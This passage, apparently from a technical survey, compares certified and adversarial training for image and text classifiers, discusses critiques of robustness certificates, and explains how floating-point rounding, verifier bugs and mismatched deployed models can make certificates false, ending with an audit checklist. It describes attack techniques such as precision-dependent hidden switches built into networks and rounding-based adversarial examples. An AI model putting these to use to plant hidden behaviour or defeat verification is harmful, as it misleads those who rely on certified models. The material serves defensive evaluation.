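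Model size and training data explain part of the difference. The 2018 network's accuracy under attack was only about eight points higher than the loss-fusion network's. Later empirically defended networks gained another 30 points with larger models, better training methods and millions of synthetic images. Certified accuracy has risen by only a few points since 2020.

### When the attacker knows the defence

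Mangal and colleagues point out that accuracy under attack depends on which attacks are used and when the test is run. For a fixed network and perturbation set, the best known estimate of this accuracy can only fall as attacks improve. Standard attacks test resistance to someone who ignores the defence, while an adaptive evaluation assumes an attacker who designs the attack around it.

Many defences have failed such evaluations. Maleki and Adibi say adaptive attacks often defeat empirical methods, and in *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe a cycle in which each new defence prompted an attack that broke it. Five defences from 2019 and 2020 at the lower end of RobustBench have clean accuracies between 79 and 94 per cent, but the best known accuracy under attack is 7.4 per cent for one and below 1.4 per cent for the other four. Three of the five appeared at leading conferences.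 The CROWN-IBP network ranks above all five despite its poor clean accuracy.

A leaderboard can't fully replace adaptive evaluation. RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* explains that adaptive tests are very slow and hard to standardise, so the project runs one fixed set of attacks and restricts which kinds of model may enter. The project also records lower accuracy figures when someone obtains them. The accuracy of one network with a component based on differential equations fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent when the evaluators added adversarial images made for a different model.

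The corrections to ordinary adversarially trained networks are much smaller, at most 0.13 points where RobustBench lists a lower figure from a second evaluation. These second evaluations mostly used attacks similar to AutoAttack, so they are a mild test. Still, the 2018 network's accuracy has stayed at 44 per cent through years of work on attacks. The failures are a stronger reason to distrust a defence with a new mechanism and a single evaluation than to distrust adversarial training itself.

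### A direct test on text

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* compared normal training, data augmentation and certified training under the same substitution sets. An attacker could replace every word with one of up to eight neighbours, subject to the language-model check described earlier. This gives the median IMDB review $10^{31}$ variants, too many to test individually.

The study used two tasks. On IMDB, a network classifies a film review as positive or negative. On SNLI, it classifies a pair of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The attacker may change only the second sentence. All the networks were small. The simplest, a bag-of-words model, combines the word embeddings without regard to order.

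Augmentation added four random variants of each training text. Certified training used interval bounds, which enclose the embeddings of a word's synonyms in a box. A learned layer first transforms the embeddings so that the box fits them more closely. Unless the boxes were drawn after that layer, no convolutional network exceeded 52.2 per cent certified accuracy on the development reviews.

The researchers then searched for harmful substitutions and computed interval certificates on 1,000 IMDB reviews and all 9,824 SNLI test examples. Each cell gives accuracy under attack, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

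| Task and network | Normal training | Augmentation | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

In every row, certified training's certified accuracy exceeds augmentation's accuracy under attack. The certified network is therefore provably more robust on these substitution sets, and a better attack or verifier cannot reverse that result. The lead is at least 30 points on IMDB but small on SNLI, at 1.6 points for the attention network. SNLI sentences are short, so a few random variants cover more of the substitutions an attacker could make. On IMDB, even augmenting with 64 variants per review did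 not make the convolutional network highly robust.

Certified training lowered clean accuracy from 89 to 81 per cent for the convolutional network on IMDB and from 83 to 79 per cent for the bag of words on SNLI. The IMDB network classified only 86 per cent of its training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help. The drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from the training method or the loose bounds rather than from the network being too small.

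When an attack fooled the certified network on IMDB, the network had usually been unsure before the attack. It had given the correct class a probability above 70 per cent in only 14 per cent of these cases, compared with 92 per cent for the normally trained network and 87 per cent for the one trained with augmentation. An operator could therefore use low confidence as a warning for the certified network, but not for the other two.

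Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over three hours. But an epoch of certified training took two to four times as long as an ordinary one.

The study left out adversarial training, because running its attack at every training step would have taken too long. It therefore shows only that certified training beats augmentation, a weaker defense. Huang and colleagues did include adversarial training in the comparison described earlier, where certified training did much better against three typos but only slightly better against three synonym substitutions.

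A model can also be made trivially robust to synonyms by giving all linked words the same embedding. In the study's test on a vocabulary of 50,000 words, following the chains of neighbours put 19,122 words into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier built on such groups would be perfectly robust to these substitutions but nearly useless for judging reviews.

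### Later comparisons

Ye and colleagues compared an undefended BERT with a certified vote on IMDB. BERT's accuracy was 91 per cent on clean text and 20.1 per cent under attack, while the vote's certified accuracy was 87.35 per cent. They conclude that the vote must score at least 87.35 per cent under the same attack. That follows only if the attack takes its replacement words from the lists that the certificate covers.

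Results from different papers are hard to rank because the synonym lists and settings vary. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports a certified accuracy of 76.45 per cent on IMDB and describes this as 7.2 per cent better than the next method, although the published figure for SAFER, the voting method of Ye and colleagues, was already higher. The same study found that SAFER lowered clean accuracy from 96 to 82 per cent in one test, because its synonym lists connect unrelated words.

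In the most recent comparison, from June 2026, Bouri and colleagues extend a method from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), which computes an upper limit $M_{ij}$ on how steeply output i can change with input j and adds these limits to the training loss. The extension also penalises limits $T_{ijk}$ on the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slopes change. On the Yahoo dataset, Bouri and colleagues report 90.7 per cent certified robust accuracy, about 23.4 per cent better than the earlier method. Both methods treat a word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space as its synonyms. The new method covers LSTMs and convolutional networks, but not Transformers.

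The theory in *S-GBT* does not explain this gain. For a change δ in the input, it bounds the change in output i by

$$\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|+\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k| .$$

But $M_{ij}$ already limits the slope everywhere in the input domain. If the straight line from the original to the changed input stays inside the domain, the first sum is a valid bound on its own, and the second can only loosen it. With one input, M = 1, T = 2 and δ = 0.5, the first term gives 0.5 and the full expression 0.75. A second-order term tightens a bound when the first term uses the slope at the original input instead of a limit over the whole domain. The gain must therefore come from how the penalties affect the trained weights, or from how the study measured accuracy.

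### The objection that a certificate is not security

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main complaint is that researchers present certificates as guarantees of security, but certificates deliver less than that. This is partly because certificates cover narrow sets of perturbations, and attackers have no reason to stay within them. An ℓp certificate generally gives no protection against someone who rotates an image, tampers with the training data or copies the model.

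A certificate for one norm can fail to cover attacks bounded in another. An ℓ∞ certificate for 8/255 lets every pixel value change by that amount, but the largest ℓ2 ball it covers has a radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03. An attacker allowed a larger ℓ2 perturbation could apply all of it to one pixel value and leave the certified set. The same problem arises in text when the attacker uses a different synonym list from the one the certificate assumes. Many certified defences assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms, which Bouri and colleagues say is often unrealistic.

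Cullen and colleagues stress most that one cannot tell from a certificate whether someone has already altered the input. Suppose a classifier takes a single number as input and changes class at 0. An attacker moves an input from −1 to 2, which makes the prediction wrong. The altered input is now 2 away from the nearest change of class, so it receives a valid certificate for a distance of 1.

This is consistent with Wong and Kolter's argument that certificates can expose adversarial examples, because they assume that the attacker moved the input by at most the certified distance. In the example the attacker moved it by 3, so the original lies outside the certified ball. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who stays within the set, so the disagreement is about whether real attackers stay within it.

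Certified models also have lower clean accuracy. At 8/255, the certified CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison above misclassify more than half of the unaltered images. Publishing certificates may also help an attacker, because they show where no adversarial example exists and so narrow the search. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

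### Replies

Mangal and colleagues defend the ℓp ball as a minimal requirement. An attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too, so a model that fails inside the ball is unsafe against both. A more realistic set of perturbations would be better, but they argue that no one can formally define which inputs mean the same to a person. Any proof must therefore use a formal substitute. This argument justifies robustness inside the ball as a first step, but it doesn't show that a certified model is safe outside it.

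Narrow perturbation sets are a problem for empirical defences too. RobustBench's figures are for an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, and a high rank does not rule out failures on rotated images. Developers can empirically test changes for which no verifier exists, but they can run the same tests on a certified model.

On clean accuracy, Mangal and colleagues reply that accuracy, robustness and fast certification do not conflict in principle, provided that inputs with different labels are far enough apart. Suppose every input of class A is at least 2r from every input of class B. Let $d_A(x)$ and $d_B(x)$ be the distances from x to the nearest input of each class, and predict A when

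$$g(x)=d_B(x)-d_A(x)$$

is positive. At an input of class A, g is at least 2r. Moving the input by a distance t changes each of the two distances by at most t, so g stays positive for every t below r. This classifier makes no mistakes, and one evaluation of g certifies each prediction.

It also requires the distance to every possible input of each class, which no one knows. The argument shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not that training can find it. For text, even the argument's premise may be false. If the list of allowed substitutes for "good" includes "bad", two reviews with opposite labels can share a variant, and no classifier can label both reviews correctly across their entire perturbation sets.

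Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other precautions. They support this with argument and parallels with privacy guarantees, not with observations of people who use certificates. They propose stating the threat model and perturbation limits with every certificate, which is reasonable whether or not users behave this way.

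### Choosing or combining the two

The choice between certified and adversarial training depends first on whether one can specify the perturbations that matter. Certified training gives the stronger result when a list of allowed substitutions or a pixel limit describes the threat well and a certifiable network is accurate enough for the task. Adversarial training with adaptive evaluation is the practical option when the threat is open-ended or the task needs a large model.

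The two methods also need different computing resources. Cullen and colleagues note that bound propagation usually takes a single pass but uses a lot of graphics memory, which limits the size of the network. Voting runs the model many times but needs only enough memory to hold it, and a user can spread the runs over many processors. The yearly verification competition covers bound propagation but not voting, so anyone choosing between the two has to measure both on their own model.

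Attacking a certified model with changes outside its perturbation set does not weaken its guarantee, and shows where that guarantee stops being useful. Passing uncertified inputs to a larger, adversarially trained model is riskier because it can break the guarantee. Suppose the small model has a certificate at x. An attacker may find a nearby input where the small model makes the same prediction but the certificate fails. The larger model then answers, and it may choose a different class. If the system instead abstains on uncertified inputs, an attacker who stays within the certified distance of x can force a refusal but not a wrong class.

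| Approach | What it establishes | Against whom | Cost | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | An upper bound on robust accuracy | Attackers no better than those tried | About 11 times the training computation with a ten-step attack | Any that one can afford to train this way |
| Augmentation | Better average accuracy on the listed changes | Accidental changes | A few extra copies of each training text | Any |
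| Input cleaning | No bound on the worst case | Simple misspellings | One extra step per input | Any |
| Trying every variant | The exact answer | Anyone limited to one or two listed changes | One run per variant | Any |
| Certified training with bound propagation | Proof for the whole perturbation set | Anyone who stays inside the set | About two to five times ordinary training time; 3 to 8 points of clean accuracy in the text tests, 10 to 36 on CIFAR-10 | Small image networks; Transformers with a few layers |
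| Certified voting | The same, with a stated chance of error | Anyone who stays inside the set | Typically 1,000 to 100,000 runs per certificate | Any that one can run that often |
| Certified model, abstaining without a certificate | Within the certified distance, no change to another class | Anyone who stays inside the set | A certificate for every input, and some refusals | As for the certificate used |
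| Certified model, attacked outside its set | Proof inside the set, an upper bound outside | Both kinds of attacker, with proof only for the first | Certification plus attack tests | As for the certificate used |

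## Checking that a certificate holds for the deployed model

A certificate is a theorem about a mathematical function, but users run a program on a particular machine, so even a sound method can give false assurance. The program may round its results, the verifier may contain a bug, the deployed model may differ from the verified one, or the reported guarantee may be broader than what was proved.

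### Rounding

Most verifiers treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round every result to the nearest number they can store. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so it can store every whole number up to $2^{24}$ = 16,777,216, but only the even ones just above that.

Suppose a network computes its margin for a single input x as

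$$(2^{24}+x)-2^{24}-0.5 .$$

Suppose a model computes its margin as $(2^{24}+x)-2^{24}-0.5$, which equals $x-0.5$ in real arithmetic. If x may move by up to 0.2 from 1.1, the margin is at least 0.4 and a verifier certifies the prediction. In single precision, however, $2^{24}+x$ rounds to $2^{24}+2$ for x = 1.1 and to $2^{24}$ for x = 0.95. The computed margins are 1.5 and −0.5, so the prediction changes inside the certified set. Double precision, with 53 binary digits, avoids this error. Subtracting $2^{24}$ from itself before adding x also avoids it, so the result depends on the order of the operations.

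Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to build hidden switches into networks. In one MNIST network, a neuron computes $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double, and this value determines whether the rest of the network changes the predicted class. The network's accuracy was 98.11 per cent in one precision and 0.11 per cent in the other. A second network had a switch that depends on the order of additions. In PyTorch on a GPU, it classified 0.11 per cent of the images correctly when it received them one at a time, and 98.11 per cent in batches of ten.

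None of the ten verifier configurations in the study reliably detected the precision switch. Deploying the network in the verifier's precision would never trigger the switch, so the result is mainly a reason to state the precision and hardware with every certificate.

An attacker can also exploit rounding without changing the weights. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked ordinary networks certified by MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on integer programming. They darkened an image until the verifier could only just certify it, found the point in the perturbation set where the margin was almost zero, and tried tiny random changes there. They tested 64 images on each of five PyTorch implementations of the same network operation and found adversarial examples in 82 of the 320 cases.

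CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images in this test and none of the darkened ones. Its looser bounds left some margin for rounding errors, but that margin is not guaranteed to be large enough. Jia and Rinard also constructed a network for which CROWN's certificate was false.

### Including rounding in the proof

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a certifier that, like LipsLev, uses a Lipschitz constant, L. It certifies an input if the margin exceeds Lε. The certifier computes in exact fractions, and its developers proved it correct with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. But their theorem assumes that the network itself runs in real arithmetic.

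For three normally trained image networks in single precision, Murray found false certificates only at ℓ2 distances between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. A search around the certified test images found none at the distances normally used for these networks. Murray then added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, and L stays the same, but in single precision the large numbers cause large rounding errors. Clean accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, but the search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates at a distance of 0.3. For a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, it refuted 370 certificates (7.9 per cent).

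Murray's remedy subtracts two bounds on the rounding error from the margin $\hat m$ that the deployed network computes:

$$\hat m(x_0)-L\varepsilon-E_0-E_\varepsilon>0 .$$

$E_0$ bounds the error at the original input, and $E_\varepsilon$ bounds it at every other input in the ball. L applies only to the real-valued margin, so the proof uses $E_0$ to go from the computed margin to the real-valued one at $x_0$, and $E_\varepsilon$ to go back to the computed margin at the changed input. In the small example, L is 1 and each error can be as large as 1, so the left-hand side is 1.5 − 0.2 − 1 − 1 = −0.7, and the certificate correctly fails the check.

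The error bounds hold for any order of additions within a weighted sum, so they cover the order changes that Szász and colleagues exploited. The method applies only to fully connected networks, and the arithmetic has to follow the usual floating-point standard. TensorFlow's single-precision arithmetic departs from this standard by replacing the smallest numbers with zero, so it requires slightly different bounds.

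The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision to measure part of the error instead of using a worst-case bound for it.

| Data | ℓ2 distance | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | Rounding partly measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
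| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |

On CIFAR-10, the loss is large because the rounding bounds grow with the length of the input vector, which is about 207 times the certified distance. A network of the same design for handwritten characters, where the ratio is 35, lost only 1.2 percentage points. In half precision, with 11 binary digits, the method certified nothing.

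A prediction that changes with the precision, hardware or batch size is a clear sign of a rounding problem. Claiming a slightly smaller distance than the one certified, such as 0.09999 instead of 0.1, does not fix the problem, because a network can magnify its rounding errors by any factor.

### Errors in the verifier

Bugs in a verifier are hard to notice because, when no one can find a counterexample, there is usually no known correct answer to check a claimed proof against. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created such answers for *SoundnessBench* by training 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept a planted counterexample only if strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 random starts, found no counterexample in the same perturbation set. In the 206 cases that remained, any claimed proof must be false.

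On two networks with average pooling, which replaces each small window of values with its mean, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs for all ten planted cases when they split on neurons. Both tools use the auto_LiRPA library, which treated the window as always moving by its own width and gave no warning when it did not. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of another verifier, Marabou, gave false proofs for 19 of 20 cases on vision Transformers. That version had earlier reported proofs for every problem in a vision Transformer benchmark at the yearly competition.

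Passing these tests is only weak evidence if the tool proves little, since a program that always answered "unknown" would also pass. The tests also can't reveal errors in operations they don't include. Kaulen and colleagues report that the competition has since adopted a benchmark of this kind, in which every problem has a counterexample.

Comparing several tools catches other mistakes. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, one for α,β-CROWN, and none for PyRAT or Vibecheck. Not all of these are false proofs, because the counts include counterexamples that a tool claimed but did not supply. Agreement between tools is weaker evidence when they share code. For example, comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would not have revealed the pooling bug. Luna has its own code for computing bounds, but LeCates and Wu do not list average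 pooling among the operations it supports.

A proof-producing verifier records its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. Suppose that in one case of the search the verifier has established m ≥ 1 − 2x and x ≤ 0.3, where m is the margin. Doubling the second inequality and adding it to the first gives m ≥ 0.4. The verifier may have needed a long search to find the multiplier 2, but the checker only has to redo the sum. It must also confirm that the cases together cover the whole perturbation set. According to Zhou and colleagues, this approach works only with particular verifiers, so it can't check the results of most other tools. The competition's organisers describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

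A formally verified certifier has a proof that its algorithm is correct, which covers every certificate it issues. Murray checked the new theory in the Rocq proof assistant, but the program used in the experiments is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Generative AI helped write both. This matters little for the theory, because Rocq checks each proof step and a reader needs to inspect only the definitions, assumptions and final statements, but Rocq would not catch errors in the Python code.

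| Check | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|
| Planted counterexamples | Operations and network sizes outside the tests |
| Agreement between tools | Code and assumptions that the tools share |
| A proof checked by a separate program | The checker, and the translation of the network and property into the proof |
| A formally verified certifier | The theorem's assumptions, and any code outside the proof |

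### A different model

Developers sometimes simplify a model to make it verifiable, for example by removing the division from a Transformer's layer normalisation. The certificate then applies only to the simplified model. Comparing the operations in the verified file with those in the deployed model reveals such a change.

Quantisation stores weights with fewer digits so that the network needs less memory. Suppose a margin is a weighted sum of 100 inputs between 0 and 1, and quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.01. Each weight changes by at most 0.005, so the margin can change by up to 0.5. A certified lower bound of 0.2 on the original margin therefore doesn't guarantee a positive margin after quantisation, and the developer has to verify the quantised network.

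Quantisation can also remove the rounding problem. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and neuron values so that every exact result is a multiple of a fixed step. If the step is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value, so the deployed program computes the same values as the verified model.

Converting the files can introduce differences too. Most developers train a network in a framework such as PyTorch and export it to ONNX, a format that many verifiers read. An export error or a misread setting, such as the stride of a pooling window, produces a different function from the trained network. The property to be verified is stored in a separate file, in a format called VNN-LIB. The first version of VNN-LIB lacked a well-defined syntax, and each tool had its own parser, with subtle differences in what it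 accepted. The 2026 competition introduced a second version with a formal grammar and ready-made parsers.

Preprocessing often happens outside the verified graph. Many image models divide pixel values by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and someone runs the verifier with ε = 8/255 on the rescaled values, the certificate covers pixel changes of only 2/255. For text, a verifier may assume one embedding per word, while the deployed tokeniser splits a rare synonym into two tokens. This shifts every later position, and the new sentence lies outside the perturbation set. Running the tokeniser on every listed substitute before computing bounds reveals this problem.

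### Reports that claim too much

Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test inputs correctly. The verifier certifies 600 of these, finds counterexamples for 120 and runs out of time on 80. Certified accuracy is 60 per cent. Counting the timeouts as safe would give 68 per cent, which is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A report with no category for unresolved inputs may have counted them as safe.

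The choice of inputs can change the result just as much. One benchmark in the 2026 competition deliberately favours difficult problems. Its designers sorted 60,000 problems by α,β-CROWN's running time and drew 36 of the benchmark's 60 problems from those that took more than 100 seconds or timed out. The share solved on this benchmark is useful for comparing tools but does not estimate certified accuracy. A developer could also select easy inputs to get a flattering figure.

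Some reports give the share of inputs that are certified, including inputs that the network misclassifies. On HIGGS, Murray's real-arithmetic check certified 82.88 per cent of the inputs, although the network's accuracy was only 71.91 per cent. Only 62.69 per cent of the inputs were both certified and correctly classified. Murray reports both shares, but a reader who saw only the 82.88 per cent could mistake it for certified accuracy.

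A certified distance is meaningful only with its norm and unit. Murray's 0.3 for MNIST is an ℓ2 radius, and the largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside that ℓ2 ball has a radius of 0.3/28, or about 0.011. On HIGGS, the distance of 0.1 applies to standardised features, so the change it allows in the original units differs from feature to feature. For certificates based on voting, readers also need the failure probability to judge how strong the claim is.

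### Auditing a certificate

An auditor who has the certificates, the model and access to the deployed system can proceed as follows.

1. **Restate the claim** in one sentence that names the model file, the perturbation set in the units of the raw input, the output property and the arithmetic. If the report does not supply one of these, ask for it before running any tests.

2. **Attack the deployed program inside the certified set.** Start with the inputs that have the smallest certified margins, and add tiny random changes to the worst points found. Accept a counterexample only if it lies exactly inside the set. The competition used to allow a small tolerance here, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for an input just outside the set. Since 2026, the organisers have required the input to satisfy its constraints exactly.

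3. **Recompute a random sample with a second tool** that does not share the first tool's library for computing bounds. If 1 per cent of the certificates were false, a sample of 300 would contain at least one of them with a probability of about 95 per cent. An answer of "unknown" from the second tool is not a contradiction. A counterexample is, provided that the deployed program reproduces it.

4. **Check the numerical slack.** Run the sample in single and double precision and with several batch sizes, and compare the differences in the scores with the certified margins. This gives only a rough idea of the error, because the worst rounding may occur elsewhere in the set. If the differences are not far smaller than the margins, ask for a proof that includes rounding. Look also for very large weights or constants that cancel each other, although an attacker can hide a large factor by spreading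 it over several layers.

5. **Confirm the deployed file.** Compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for both the verified file and the one in use. Then send the same raw inputs through the complete deployed system and through the verified model, and compare the scores. The second test is necessary because a matching hash does not rule out different preprocessing.

If a counterexample from step 2 or 3 is reproduced, the certificate for that input is wrong and all the others need review. If step 5 shows a mismatch, the developer has to verify the deployed model again.

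### What a report must state

- The exact model file with its hash, and any simplification or quantisation.
- The precision, software and hardware of the deployed system, and whether the proof includes rounding.
- The perturbation set, with its norm, radius and units, or with the full substitution lists and the number of changes allowed.
- All preprocessing, including tokenisation, and whether it lies inside the verified graph.
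- The output property, and whether it refers to the true class or the predicted one.
- The verifier's version, settings and time limit, and any independent check of its results.
- The number of inputs tested and the rule for choosing them.
- Separate counts of inputs that are misclassified, certified, refuted and unresolved.
- The size of the certified margins, so that readers can compare them with the rounding error.
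- For voting, the failure probability per certificate, the number of copies and the share of abstentions.
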